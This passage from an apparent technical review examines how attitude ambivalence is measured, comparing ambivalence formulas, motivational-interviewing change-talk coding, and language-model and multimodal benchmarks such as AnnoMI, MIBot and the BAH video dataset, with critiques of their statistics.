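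The index does add information to a single scale, though. Hahn and colleagues had a statistical model sort pictures into fruit, starchy foods, meat and sweets. Using only the scale from negative to positive, the model identified none of the starchy foods. When the index was added, it identified 35% of them, and the share of sweets it identified rose from 47% to 73%. The share of meat it identified fell from 90% to 84%.

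The meat pictures also show why the index has to be calculated separately for each person. The participants' own scores averaged only 6, so the typical person's positivity and negativity ratings must have been far apart. But the average ratings were 49 for positivity and 60 for negativity, and putting those into the formula gives about 43, which would mean strong ambivalence. Some people liked the meat and others disliked it, so averaging their ratings first makes disagreement between people look like conflict within one person. Benchmark designers could make the same mistake by treating coders' disagreement about a message as a sign that its writer is ambivalent.

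### A rival formula

Priester and Petty (1996), in *The Gradual Threshold Model of Ambivalence*, wanted a formula that would predict how conflicted people feel. They asked 323 students to rate the good and bad sides of things such as legalised abortion, a brand of hamburger and their own mothers, from 0 to 10, and to say how much conflict they felt. When the weaker side was 0 or 1, students with a stronger dominant side reported less conflict. When it was above 1, the strength of the dominant side made no detectable difference. The formula that Priester and Petty built from this pattern is

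$$A = 5W^{0.4} - S^{1/W}$$

The power of 0.4 means that the first reservations matter most and later ones add less. The exponent $1/W$ shrinks the influence of the stronger side as the weaker side grows. The formula needs ratings that start at 1, so Priester and Petty added 1 to theirs. The four-point ratings used above can go in unchanged, although the formula was designed for longer scales:

| Attitude to exercise | P | N | Griffin index | Gradual threshold model |
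|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torn | 4 | 4 | 4 | 7.3 |
| Keen, with a reservation | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4.6 |
| Indifferent | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.0 |
| Keen | 4 | 1 | −0.5 | 1.0 |

The two columns have different units, so only the order and spacing of the scores are comparable. The formulas differ most for people with one very strong feeling and a moderate opposing one. Suppose someone rates their dread of exercise at 3 out of 10. If their enthusiasm rises from 3 to 10, their Griffin index falls from 3 to −0.5, which counts as one-sided. Their score on Priester and Petty's threshold model falls only from 7.3 to 6.9, because in that model strong enthusiasm does little to reduce the ambivalence of someone with a moderate dread.

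Neither formula is clearly better at predicting reported conflict. In Priester and Petty's first experiment, the Griffin index correlated 0.44 with reported conflict and the threshold model 0.42. In two later experiments, where students read lists of good and bad traits of invented people, the figures were 0.50 and 0.52. Riketta (2000), in *Discriminative Validation of Numerical Indices of Attitude Ambivalence*, ran a similar test with 100 German students and got 0.62 for the Griffin index and 0.54 for the threshold model. An overall correlation is a crude test, and Priester and Petty's later experiments reproduced the threshold pattern. But scores from the two formulas correlate at about 0.9, so the simpler one is good enough for most purposes.

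### Objective and felt ambivalence

Both formulas calculate *objective ambivalence*, which some researchers call potential ambivalence. *Felt ambivalence* is the conflict a person reports, for example by agreeing that they feel torn. "Objective" means only that the researcher calculates the conflict from ratings of the two sides instead of asking about it. The name is slightly misleading, since those ratings are also self-reports.

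People with high objective ambivalence often don't feel very conflicted. Thompson, Zanna and Griffin found a correlation of 0.40 between objective ambivalence and felt conflict, so each accounts for only 16% of the variation in the other. Newby-Clark, McGregor and Zanna (2002), in *Thinking and Caring About Cognitive Inconsistency*, found correlations from 0.18 to 0.39 for capital punishment and abortion. Pauer, Rutjens and van Harreveld (2026), in *The experience of recurring ambivalence and its relation to effortful problem-focused coping*, found a correlation of 0.21 among 496 people in the UK. The participants had all chosen a topic they already felt ambivalent about, which probably lowered the correlation by excluding people who felt no conflict.

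The lowest correlation, 0.09, is statistically indistinguishable from zero. It comes from Ng and two co-authors (2022), who asked 136 students in Singapore about flu vaccination. However, the students read a message promoting vaccination between the two measurements, so some may have changed their minds.

One reason for the gap is that people can hold two conflicting views without thinking of both at once. Newby-Clark and colleagues timed people's answers to the one-sided questions. Objective ambivalence predicted felt ambivalence better among people who answered quickly and took about the same time on each side. In a further study, some women wrote down their favourable and unfavourable views of abortion three times before reporting how torn they felt. This made objective ambivalence a much better predictor of felt ambivalence, but only among women who disliked being inconsistent.

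Having to decide can also bring the conflict to mind. Pauer and colleagues describe a large study that followed people through daily life, in which they did not feel their objective ambivalence until they faced a choice. If chatbot users are similar, someone who has calmly discussed exercise for ten messages may start to feel torn when the chatbot offers to plan Monday's session.

The two kinds of ambivalence appear differently in text. "Exercise would help my blood sugar, and it would take up my evenings" gives both sides but no sign that the writer is troubled. "I keep going round in circles about this" shows conflict without giving either side. An annotator who labels both messages "ambivalent" should also record which kind of evidence each contains, because the two have different uses. *Betwixt and between*, a review of 36 studies of environmental behaviour, suggests that felt ambivalence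 is the kind that affects what people do. But a chatbot that detects only that a user feels torn still has to find out what they are torn between.

### Messages that resemble ambivalence

Chat users don't fill in rating scales, so the evidence for each side has to come from what they write, sometimes in answer to a follow-up question. Each of the following invented messages could come from someone whose doctor has recommended exercise.

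"There's a walking group near me. I could go, I suppose. Or not." The writer is more likely to be *indifferent* than ambivalent, because they give no reason for going or for staying away. To check, a chatbot could ask separately what would be good and what would be bad about going. An indifferent person will have little to say either time. The answer affects what the chatbot should say next, as Stapels and Eyssel suggest that people with neutral attitudes may be interested in more positive information, whereas ambivalent people may benefit more from information about their particular worries.

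"I can't say what I think of weight training. Is it safe with my eye problems?" Here the obstacle seems to be a *lack of information*. The writer has not yet formed the opinions that could conflict. The best test is to answer the question. If the user then starts planning, information was what they needed, but if they immediately raise a new objection, ambivalence becomes more likely. (More facts may not help a user whose goal is still unformed.)

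A lack of information can also make people feel torn. In Priester and Petty's experiments, people who had read one good trait of a stranger reported more conflict than people who had read several, though neither group had read any bad ones. Priester and Petty suggest that people who know little suspect there is bad news they haven't heard. The psychologist Glen Hass objected that this is uncertainty, not ambivalence. Either way, someone who knows little about exercise may say "I feel torn" without having anything against it.

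A user's message that says "I've had the gym's sign-up page open for three weeks" shows *hesitancy* but not its cause. A chatbot would have to ask what has kept the user from signing up. "The fee" is a practical obstacle, while "part of me doesn't want to go" is a sign of ambivalence. Hesitant speech is no easier to interpret, since people also pause to plan their next words, as Gu, Luo and Guo (2026) point out in *Multimodal Ambivalence and Hesitancy Recognition with Bidirectional Audio—Text Cross-Attention*.

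A user who says of exercise, "I really want to do this, but I've given up on every plan I ever started," is expressing a fear of failing. The word "but" makes the statement look two-sided, though the second half is not an objection to exercise. The chatbot could ask whether anything would still put the user off if they knew they would succeed. If nothing would, an easy first step will probably help more than a discussion of the pros and cons of exercise. The user may be in favour of exercise and still be ambivalent about attempting it, because an attempt could improve their health or end in another failure.

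A user who tells a chatbot, "What a great plan, thank you! I'll see how the week goes," may be praising the plan only out of politeness and tactfully refusing it. The chatbot could check by making it easy to refuse, saying that it's fine if the plan doesn't appeal. "Honestly, it doesn't" would suggest resistance, whereas "I like the walks, but I dread the mornings" would suggest ambivalence. Users may also seem ambivalent when they aren't, because they mention both sides in order to sound fair-minded. Ng cites research in which people who expressed ambivalence about controversial issues conveyed a positive image of themselves.

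When a user writes "I used to think exercise was a waste of time, but now I miss it if I skip a day", the tenses show a *change of mind*. A change of mind is harder to identify when the user doesn't mention one, for instance if they call the gym pointless in their second message and ask what membership costs in their ninth. They may have changed their mind, or they may have held both views throughout and expressed whichever was stronger at the time. The second possibility fits Pauer and colleagues' account, in which felt conflict comes and goes. The chatbot can ask whether the gym still seems pointless to them.

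### Two sides, one object, one moment

Annotators should therefore base the label "ambivalent" on evidence of two sides, about one object, at one moment. When a user reports conflict without giving the sides, annotators can record felt ambivalence but should mark the sides as unknown.

The annotator has to decide what the attitude is about before looking for its positive and negative sides. "I'd love to be fitter, but I hate the gym" is ambivalent about joining a gym, because getting fitter is a reason to join, but it expresses only the positive side about getting fitter.

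"One moment" means that the person holds both views at the same time, even if they write them down at different times. A reason for exercising in the second message and a reason against it in the ninth can together count as ambivalence if the user hasn't dropped the first reason by then. An annotator who sees only the ninth message would miss the ambivalence, and one who reads the whole conversation but ignores the order of the messages would mistake some changes of mind for ambivalence.

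## Coding ambivalence in what people say in counselling

Since the 1990s, researchers who study motivational interviewing have labelled both sides of ambivalence in what clients say, the statements for change and those against it. They wanted to check whether counsellors were using the method properly. A good counsellor is supposed to draw out change talk, the client's own statements in favour of change, so the researchers labelled the clients' words as well as the counsellors'. Many tests of whether a language model can follow someone's motivation through a conversation now use those labels.

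### How the Skill Code works

The labels come from the Motivational Interviewing Skill Code, which dates from 1997. Before listening to a recording, coders need to know which change the session is about and in which direction, for example stopping smoking or exercising more. *Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC) 2.5*, by Houck, Moyers and colleagues, has them go through the recording three times. On the first pass, they listen without stopping and rate the session as a whole, for instance on the counsellor's empathy. On the second, they split the speech into *utterances*, each one complete thought, so a sentence with one reason for changing and one against makes two utterances. On the third, they give every utterance exactly one code.

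Client utterances are change talk, sustain talk or neutral. Neutral covers facts, stories, questions to the counsellor and anything unrelated to the target change. Change talk and sustain talk also get a subcode, with a plus sign for change and a minus sign for staying the same. The examples here are invented:

| Subcode | Change talk (+) | Sustain talk (−) |
|---|---|---|
| Desire | "I'd love to be a non-smoker." | "I enjoy it too much." |
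| Ability | "I can manage this." | "I'd never last a week." |
| Reason | "It makes me cough." | "It calms me down." |
| Need | "I need to stop." | "I need one with my coffee." |
| Commitment | "I'm quitting on Monday." | "I'm going to carry on." |
| Taking steps | "I threw out my ashtrays yesterday." | "I stocked up this week." |
| Other | "It's got a bit out of hand." | "It's not really a problem." |

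Suppose a smoker talks to a counsellor about quitting. A coder would probably split and label the speech like this:

| Utterance | Code | Reason for the code |
|---|---|---|
| I smoke about ten a day. | Neutral | A fact |
| I know I should quit, | Reason + | "Should" counts as a reason to change |
| but it's the only break I get. | Reason − | A benefit of smoking |
| My daughter hates the smell. | Neutral | Someone else's opinion |
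| I want to stop before she starts school. | Desire + | Wants the change |
| I gave up once, years ago, | Neutral | The distant past |
| but I don't think I could do it again. | Ability − | Doubts being able to change |
| I need one to get through a night shift. | Need − | Needs the old behaviour |
| I could try leaving them at home on Sundays. | Commitment + | A realistic option |

Some of these rulings are not obvious. The daughter's dislike of the smell would count as change talk if the smoker said they wanted to please her, but coders are not supposed to infer that wish themselves. Miller, Moyers and colleagues (2008) write in *Manual for the Motivational Interviewing Skill Code (MISC) Version 2.1* that coders need about 40 hours of training before they agree well enough with one another.

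The usual summary of a client's speech is the percentage of change talk, which leaves out neutral utterances:

$$\%CT = 100 \times \frac{\text{change talk}}{\text{change talk} + \text{sustain talk}}$$

The smoker has three utterances on each side, so the result is 50%.

This percentage counts all change talk equally, although there is evidence that some kinds predict change better than others. Miller and colleagues describe research led by their co-author Paul Amrhein in which only commitment language directly predicted whether clients changed their behaviour. Statements of desire, ability, reasons and need predicted later commitment language, so their effect was indirect. In highly structured sessions, what clients said near the end predicted the outcome best, and their commitment at the start did not predict it.

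### No code for ambivalence

A reader of the coded speech can see that the smoker is torn, but no code records it. Miller and colleagues do note that plus and minus codes in the same turn reflect ambivalence. In one of their examples, a client says "I know I ought to exercise more", complains about getting up in the morning, then adds that exercise would do them good, which coders mark as plus, minus, plus. The manual provides no total for such turns, so anyone who wants to count them has to do so from the codes.

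If a client says "I want to, but I don't want to" and the counsellor repeats it back, coders can give the counsellor's sentence a single code for both sides of the ambivalence. But they have to split the client's sentence into two utterances, coded as desire plus and desire minus.

Inferring ambivalence from pairs of codes therefore depends on how coders split the speech, and some mixed statements never produce a pair. Houck and colleagues give rulings on several:

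| What the client says | Code | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| "I want to, but I don't want to" | Desire +, desire − | Nothing |
| Wants to change and needs to, but has no confidence; the coder finds it all in one utterance | Ability − | Both pieces of change talk |
| "I'm not sure yet what I want to do about alcohol" | Neutral | The indecision |
| "5", when asked for readiness from 0 to 10 | Neutral | Whether the client is torn or indifferent |

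When two thoughts are mistakenly grouped into one utterance, coders label only the last. They would then code the smoker's "I know I should quit, but it's the only break I get" only as sustain talk, or only as change talk if the halves were reversed.

The percentage of change talk loses more information. A client who alternates between arguing for and against quitting (+ − + − + −) scores 50%, and so does one who argues against it for half the session and then for it (− − − + + +), although the first is torn and the second has changed their mind. Unlike the Griffin index, the percentage also leaves out how much the client said on each side, so one remark each way gives the same score as forty each way.

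A plus and a minus in one statement do not always mean ambivalence. Doubts about ability count as sustain talk, so "I really want to quit, but I don't think I can" gets both a plus and a minus. As with the person who had given up on every exercise plan, the second half expresses a fear of failing, not an objection to the change. With the subcodes, an analyst could ignore minus codes for ability and look only for desires, needs and reasons on both sides. But many of the datasets for testing language models no longer include the subcodes.

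Counsellors' questions also affect the balance between change talk and sustain talk. If a counsellor asks what a client likes about drinking, an honest answer is sustain talk, even from someone who has firmly decided to stop. Motivational interviewing trains counsellors to ask much more often about reasons for changing, so a high percentage of change talk partly reflects the counsellor's questions.

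*Evaluation of Motivational Interviewing Counsellors with Task-Aware Multi-Stage LLM-Based Simulated Clients* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests counselling programs on smokers simulated by GPT-5.2. It turns the pairing of codes into an explicit rule, counting ambivalence as expressed once the smoker has voiced at least one motivation and one barrier. The rule is easy to apply, but it would count almost any frank conversation about smoking, including one with a person who wants to quit but doubts that they can.

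The simulated smoker then has to produce enough change talk before agreeing to discuss next steps. Zhu and colleagues keep a running score over a window of ten turns, which rises with change talk and falls with sustain talk, and the smoker moves on once it reaches 3. A smoker who makes three remarks in favour of change and none against reaches that score, but so does one who makes six in favour and three against and still has plenty of reservations.

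### AnnoMI and its ten experts

Privacy rules keep most recordings of real counselling from researchers. The main public substitute is AnnoMI, a collection of acted sessions used for several of the stage-of-change results. *Creation, Analysis and Evaluation of AnnoMI, a Dataset of Expert-Annotated Counselling Dialogues* (Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes 133 conversations from online demonstration videos, 110 showing good motivational interviewing and 23 showing bad. Ten experienced practitioners labelled the transcripts. To save money, all ten labelled only seven of the conversations, and the other 126 had one labeller each.

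For expert agreement on those seven conversations, Lim, Jung and Kim (2025), in *Evaluating motivational interview quality using large language models and hidden Markov models*, give a kappa of 0.74 for what the counsellor was doing but only 0.47 for whether the client's talk was change, sustain or neutral. Wu and colleagues caution against comparing AnnoMI's agreement with that of smaller teams, since ten people are less likely to agree than two or three. This is only partly convincing, because the version of kappa for larger groups averages over pairs of coders, so adding coders does not automatically lower it.

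The length of AnnoMI's utterances may explain more of the disagreement. A counsellor's utterance can contain both advice and a question, in which case the expert picks the main one. If clients' utterances are as long, an expert has to choose one label for "I know I should quit, but it's the only break I get". One expert could reasonably choose change talk and another sustain talk, which would count as disagreement even if both thought the client was torn.

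Because the clients are actors, they also can't confirm whether a label was right. Someone playing an ambivalent smoker may have no mixed feelings about smoking. Wu and colleagues asked their annotators whether the clients resembled real ones, and four of the six who replied agreed at least somewhat.

### GPT-4o on the acted sessions

Lim and colleagues gave 40 AnnoMI sessions to OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, and three other models. The models labelled each client utterance using only the conversation up to that point, as a chatbot would have to, whereas the human annotators could also look at what came next.

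| Coder | Accuracy against the AnnoMI label | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 | 60% | 0.42 |
| Llama-3 70B | 49% | 0.30 |
| Gemma 7B | 47% | 0.15 |
| Ten experts, with one another | – | 0.47 |

GPT-4o's accuracy and kappa together imply that about 45% agreement would be expected by chance. This would fit sessions where roughly 60% of the client's utterances are neutral, 25% are change talk and 15% are sustain talk. If the real shares are close to these, a program that always answered "neutral" would be right as often as GPT-4.

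In their instructions, Lim and colleagues define the category "away from change" to include resistance, ambivalence and a focus on staying the same. The label therefore doesn't distinguish clients who are torn from those who flatly refuse to change. Under the Skill Code, by contrast, half of a two-sided remark counts as change talk.

GPT-4o also scored the strength of each utterance, from −5 (strongly away from change) to +5 (strongly towards it). Human coders used the same scale in version 2.0 of the Skill Code. Version 2.1 reduced the scale to high, medium and low and made it optional because coders could not use it reliably, and version 2.5 dropped it. AnnoMI has no human strength scores to compare with GPT-4o's, but a psychiatrist reviewed GPT-4o's scores and found them plausible.

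Lim and colleagues then fed the scores to a *hidden Markov model*, a statistical method for inferring something unobservable from a series of clues. Here the clues are the scores, and the unobservable thing is the client's motivation, which is always in one of three states: towards change, away from change, or undetermined. The method assumes that the next state depends only on the current one, and that each state tends to produce certain scores. The joint probability of a series of states $s_1, \dots, s_T$ and scores $x_1, \dots, x_T$ is

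$$P(s, x) = \pi(s_1)\, b(x_1 \mid s_1) \prod_{t=2}^{T} a(s_{t-1}, s_t)\, b(x_t \mid s_t)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability of starting in a state, $a$ the probability of moving from one state to the next, and $b$ the probability of a score in a given state. One algorithm finds the values that best fit the scores, and another finds the likeliest series of states for each session.

Unlike the percentage of change talk, this approach takes into account the order of the client's remarks. It can therefore distinguish a client who keeps alternating between "towards" and "away" from one who changes their mind and crosses over once.

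The method can also miss ambivalence. Suppose clients stay in the same state with a probability of 0.8 and switch to the opposite state with a probability of 0.2 (ignoring the undetermined state). A client who has been arguing against quitting makes one mildly favourable remark, then goes back to arguing against it. Staying in the "away" state throughout has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, while switching to "towards" and back has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The remark may be the only sign that the client is ambivalent, but the method would register it as a change of state only if it were more than 16 times as likely in the "towards" state as in the "away" state.

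Lim and colleagues wanted to tell good counselling from bad, not to identify ambivalent clients. They found that clients moved freely between states in the good demonstrations and mostly stayed "away" in the bad ones. The distance between the two tables of transition probabilities was 1.54, where 0 would mean identical tables. But scoring the bad sessions with GPT-4 instead of GPT-4o shifted their table by 1.42, almost as much as the difference between good and bad counselling.

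Single sessions were too short for the method, so Lim and colleagues pooled them in groups of seven. Their abstract gives an accuracy of 0.80 for predicting whether counselling was good or bad, and their detailed results give 0.86 with equal numbers of good and bad groups. Both figures are weaker than they look because the groups overlapped. There were only ten bad sessions, so any two groups of seven bad sessions shared at least four. When the method classified a group of bad sessions, it had already learned from groups containing many of the same sessions. Lim and colleagues concede that the overlap may slightly inflate the results, but this seems to understate the problem.

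In a second test, with three good groups for every bad one, the accuracy was 0.84. Always answering "good" would have scored 0.75, and the method identified only 40% of the bad groups. The difference between the groups also shows little about real clients, because the makers of a video with a title like "how not to do it" probably told the actor playing the client to resist change.

### Smokers who talked to a chatbot

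The best source for conversations with real clients who type their answers is *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot* (Ali, Mahmood and colleagues, 2025), a study of MIBot, which uses GPT-4o to counsel smokers. The researchers paid 106 people who smoked at least five cigarettes a day to talk to the chatbot. They mostly chose smokers with little confidence that they could quit.

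To label the conversations, Ali and colleagues built AutoMISC, which applies a simplified Skill Code. GPT-4o first splits each turn into utterances, then labels each client utterance as change talk, sustain talk or neutral, with up to five earlier turns as context. Two experts in motivational interviewing and two engineering students labelled ten of the conversations by hand. The group's agreement on the client codes was 0.67, and AutoMISC's agreement with the two experts was 0.63 and 0.69.

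These figures are much better than AnnoMI's, perhaps because all the conversations are about smoking and many of the messages are very short. But the raters all labelled the same 241 client utterances, so their agreement doesn't show whether GPT-4o splits turns correctly. If it fails to split a sentence that expresses both sides of a client's ambivalence, the label will miss one of them.

AutoMISC's instructions also differ from the manual. They give "I've tried to quit before and failed" as an example of sustain talk, whereas Houck and colleagues usually treat past attempts as neutral. If AutoMISC counted the invented smoker's old attempt as sustain talk, the percentage of change talk would fall from 50% to 43%.

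In one of the published conversations, a smoker says that stopping would be stressful and wonders what to do with their hands. When the chatbot asks what they are curious about, they answer "how much money i would save", and they like the thought of spending it on home decor. Several turns later they write "but i would be bored". They never give reasons for and against stopping in the same message, and most of their messages mean little without the chatbot's question. A coder would have to follow the whole conversation to find the ambivalence.

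On average, change talk made up 59% of the participants' change and sustain talk, compared with 53% in a collection of good counselling demonstrations and 23% in bad ones. Ali and colleagues take this as a sign of motivation. But the average does not show how many of the smokers were ambivalent, and individuals varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 26 points.

Unlike AnnoMI, the study also includes the clients' own account of how they felt about quitting. They filled in three *readiness rulers*, rating from 0 to 10 how important quitting was to them, how confident they were of succeeding, and how ready they were to start. They did this before the conversation, straight after it and a week later.

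| Ruler | Before | After | A week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | 5.7 | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| Confidence | 2.8 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| Readiness | 5.2 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

The rise in confidence over the week was clear, and the rise in importance was small but statistically significant. The rise in readiness could be due to chance. There was no control group, so the chatbot may not have caused all of the rise in confidence. People chosen for an unusually low score tend to score higher the next time even if nothing has happened in between, and paid participants may give the answers they think the researchers want.

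The rulers are a useful but limited check on a model's reading of the text because, like other single scales, they don't distinguish a torn smoker from an indifferent one. They are better for distinguishing ambivalence from fear of failing. Someone who puts 9 for importance and 2 for confidence probably wants to quit but expects to fail, which coders using the Skill Code would record as a mixture of change and sustain talk. Ali and colleagues have released the conversations with the ratings, so other researchers can check whether a model's labels match what the smokers reported.

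### Real sessions and a newer model

Real counselling sessions may be harder to code than demonstrations or typed chats. *Leveraging Multimodal Self-Consistency Reasoning in Coding Motivational Interviewing for Alcohol Use Reduction* (Han, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of counsellors talking to college students about drinking. Trained coders had used the Skill Code to label 898 client utterances from five sessions: 371 as change talk, 135 as sustain talk and 392 as neutral. The model was Qwen3-Omni-30B, a mid-sized open model that can process audio.

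When asked only for a label, the model was right 46% of the time. Always answering "neutral" would have scored 44%. Han and colleagues then used four prompts, which directed the model to the wording, the tone of voice, the strength of evidence for each label, and a comparison of the labels. They ran each prompt three times and took the majority of the 12 answers. Accuracy rose to 53% and macro-F1 rose from 42% to 46%. Giving the model the transcript as well as the audio raised accuracy to 55% and macro-F1 to 50%.

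Language models may be able to code real sessions despite this result. Much stronger models exist, and this one was given each utterance without the surrounding conversation. Human coders need that context to know what a client who says "yeah, probably" is agreeing to. Some of the errors also came from unfamiliarity with the coding rules. Coders count a student's remark that drinking on weekdays ruins the next day's classes as a reason to change, but the model tended to label such remarks neutral because they contain no promise to do anything.

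Han and colleagues observe that one utterance can contain weak signals of both change and sustain talk, and give this as a reason for taking several readings. The vote then reduces those readings to one label. If seven readings are "change talk" and five are "sustain talk", the label is change talk, just as if all 12 had agreed. A close vote might be a sign that the client is torn, but it could equally mean that the recording is unclear or that the prompts favour different labels.

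### What it means to match a human coder

On AnnoMI, GPT-4o agrees with expert coding at a kappa of 0.53, slightly higher than the 0.47 between the experts themselves. The comparison is rough because the experts' figure comes from only seven conversations and uses a different version of kappa. Taken at face value, it suggests that GPT-4o agrees with an expert about as well as a second expert would.

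That is less impressive than it sounds, because the experts agree only moderately. Suppose an expert gave the right label to 80% of utterances. A perfect model would match the expert on only those 80%. A model that scored 85% would have to share some of the expert's mistakes, so it would be less accurate than the perfect model despite its higher score. When one person's labels are the ground truth, a score near the level of human agreement can't show whether the model is better than the experts, equal to them, or wrong in the same ways.

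The way researchers calculate agreement can also make human coders look more consistent than they are. *Advancing methods for reliably assessing motivational interviewing fidelity*, which used interviews from five trials on alcohol and drug use, found that coders generally agreed more on session totals than on individual utterances. Two coders can each count 20 instances of change talk without picking the same 20. Totals may be good enough for judging a counsellor, but a chatbot has to respond to each message.

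Overall agreement is also a poor measure of how well a model codes two-sided remarks. To recognise ambivalence from these codes, a model has to find both the change talk and the sustain talk. If it finds 70% of each and its errors are independent, it will find both in only 49% of two-sided remarks.

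## Ambivalence in recorded speech and video

The Skill Code has labels for both sides of ambivalence but none for ambivalence itself. González-González and colleagues built a dataset that does label it, the Behavioural Ambivalence/Hesitancy dataset (BAH). It consists of 1,427 short videos in which 300 people in Canada talk to a webcam about things they do or avoid doing. The first release, described in *BAH Dataset for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition in Videos for Behavioural Change*, had 1,118 videos of 224 people. Because BAH includes the words, the voice and the picture, researchers can compare how much evidence each provides and estimate what a chatbot misses when it has only text.

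### The questions and the labels

An avatar on a website asked participants seven questions in random order. To draw out ambivalence, it asked about "something you enjoy doing but wish you stopped doing", such as a guilty pleasure, or an activity they wanted to take up but had not. To draw out hesitancy, it asked about "something you could have done already but haven't done yet". The other five questions were meant to draw out neutral, positive, negative, willing and resistant answers. Participants did not know the purpose of each question and could skip any of them. The average answer lasted 27 seconds, or about 65 words at an ordinary speaking speed.

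Three trained annotators labelled the videos by how people answered, rather than by which question they were answering. Following a codebook, they looked for moments when a person had competing positive and negative feelings or thoughts about the same thing at the same time, or had not fully decided whether to do something. Hesitating over a word, or over how to answer, did not count. They found qualifying moments in 778 videos, especially in answers to the question about guilty pleasures. These moments last 4.3 seconds on average and make up 17% of the footage.

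The codebook lists cues of five kinds:

| Kind of cue | Examples | Most common |
|---|---|---|
| Language | "Umm", hedges, corrections, excuses, statements for or against a behaviour | Filler sounds |
| Voice | Pauses, cut-off words, sighs, changes of speed | Pauses |
| Face | Frowns, pressed lips, shifts of gaze | Shifts of gaze |
| Body | Shrugs, looking away, shaking the head | Shaking the head |
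| Mismatch | Saying yes while shaking the head | Face against words |

Annotators first watched each video without taking notes. They then marked where each moment began and ended, checked the boundaries, and recorded the cues. If they were unsure, they could turn off the sound or the picture, watch the speaker's other videos to learn how that person normally spoke, or discuss the case with a lead annotator. In 54% of cases they cited language, voice, face and body together.

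All three annotators labelled a sample of about ten videos, and only one annotator labelled each of the rest. The kappas of 0.65 for whole videos and 0.41 for frames come from that sample, which is too small to give precise figures. If about half of the ten videos were ambivalent, each video on which one annotator disagreed with the other two would lower kappa by about 0.13, so 0.65 corresponds to two or three such videos. Timing explains part of the lower agreement on frames. Two annotators who mark the same four-second moment but start a second apart agree on three seconds and disagree on two.

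### One label for several states

BAH has a single yes/no label for ambivalence and hesitancy. Suppose one person says, "I haven't booked the dentist because I can't get time off," and another says, "I haven't booked the dentist because I'm scared, but my tooth is killing me." The codebook lists excuses and lack of opportunity as cues, so an annotator could reasonably label both answers "yes". A chatbot should offer the first person an evening appointment and talk to the second about their fear, but it couldn't choose between these replies from the label alone.

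The "no" label is just as broad. It covers people who would never join a gym, people who go every day, and people describing what they do after waking up. A system with a perfect score on BAH might still be unable to tell a resistant user from one who is ready to act.

Pereira, Fernandes and Barros (2026), in *BROTHER*, tried to measure hesitancy and ambivalence separately. Their program looks for hesitant language, such as fillers and hedges, in each sentence. It looks for ambivalent language across the whole transcript, which makes sense because a person can give a reason for exercising at the start of an answer and a reason against it at the end. But Pereira and colleagues could check their measurements only against the joint label, so they couldn't tell whether either one picked out the right state. The recorded cues might help to separate the two states, because a moment with both positive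 and negative statements is better evidence of ambivalence than one with only pauses and an excuse.

### Words, voice and face

The standard test set contains 525 videos, 318 of which have the label "yes". A program that always answered "no" would get a macro-F1 of 0.283, one that always answered "yes" would get 0.377, and tossing a coin would give about 0.49. Several of González-González and colleagues' own baselines do worse than the coin:

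| Model | What it received | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on BAH | Face | 0.445 |
| Trained on BAH | Voice | 0.455 |
| Trained on BAH | Transcript | 0.559 |
| Trained on BAH | Voice and transcript | 0.437 |
| Trained on BAH | Face and transcript | 0.561 |
| Trained on BAH | Face, voice and transcript | 0.593 |
| Video-LLaVA | Video | 0.283 |
| Video-LLaVA | Video and a definition about change | 0.377 |
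| Video-LLaVA | Video, transcript and the same definition | 0.395 |
| Video-LLaVA | Video, transcript and a definition about conflicting feelings | 0.634 |

The trained models in the table learned to label single frames, and the researchers then took the highest one-second average as the score for the whole video. This may explain why adding the voice to the transcript made the result so much worse. A model designed for whole videos scored 0.566 from faces alone, slightly higher than the transcript model.

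González-González and colleagues tested Video-LLaVA, a small language model that can also process images, without training it on BAH. With the simplest prompt, it answered "non-ambivalent" for every video. With a definition of ambivalence as wanting and not wanting to change, it scored exactly the same as a program that always answers "ambivalent". It did better than a coin toss only when it had the transcript and a definition that mentioned conflicting feelings, and it then beat all the trained baselines. The results varied so much between prompts that testing only one could have been misleading. Current models are far stronger, so these scores are poor evidence of what today's chatbots can do.

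The score of 0.283 has nevertheless become the official baseline for a series of competitions. Gu and colleagues cite it as a sign of the task's difficulty, although it is only the score for always answering "no". Their own system, which uses the voice and transcript but not the picture, reached 0.702.

Later studies show more clearly that the words carry most of the signal:

| Study | Transcript | Voice | Face | Test material |
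|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira and colleagues | 0.728 | 0.632 | 0.470 | 124 validation videos |
| Ryumina and colleagues | 0.721 | 0.693 | 0.613 | 525 test videos |

The lower row comes from Ryumina, Markitantov and colleagues (2026), in *Team RAS in 11th ABAW Competition*. Their full system starts from the transcript and adjusts the result using the voice, face and background, which raised the score on the 525 videos from 0.721 to 0.741.

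### The ABAW competitions

ABAW (Affective & Behavior Analysis in-the-Wild) is a series of workshops with competitions in recognising emotion and behaviour. *HSEmotion Team at the 11th ABAW Challenge* (Bakin and Savchenko, 2026) reports that the 2025 competition on ambivalence and hesitancy scored every frame, while the two in 2026 scored whole videos. Results from the two years are therefore not comparable.

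Five teams submitted predictions to the first of the 2026 competitions. In *From Affect to Complex Behavior*, Kollias, Tzirakis and colleagues (2026) report the teams' macro-F1 scores on a test set with hidden labels. Pereira and colleagues won with 0.727, using a vote among 15 models. A team that fine-tuned Qwen3-Omni-30B, the model Han and colleagues used for counselling sessions, came fourth with 0.675. This team judged the videos in five-second segments, so it could easily have missed ambivalence when the reasons for and against came more than five seconds apart.

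In the next competition, Ryumina and colleagues scored 0.782 on the private test set with all channels and 0.742 with the transcript alone. *Multimodal Ambivalence and Hesitancy Recognition via Cross-Attention and Gated Fusion* (2026) reports that this set had only 152 videos from 30 people, and that a four-point difference is roughly six videos. The gain could be luck, but the full system also beat the transcript alone on the validation videos and the 525 public test videos, so the voice and picture probably help a little.

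Bakin and Savchenko rely on the transcript even more heavily. If a classifier that uses only the transcript finds too little sign of ambivalence or hesitancy, their system can output "no" regardless of the face and voice. Their best score was 0.73, which is probably too high because they chose the system's settings on the same 525 videos they used to score it.

### Looking for conflict between channels

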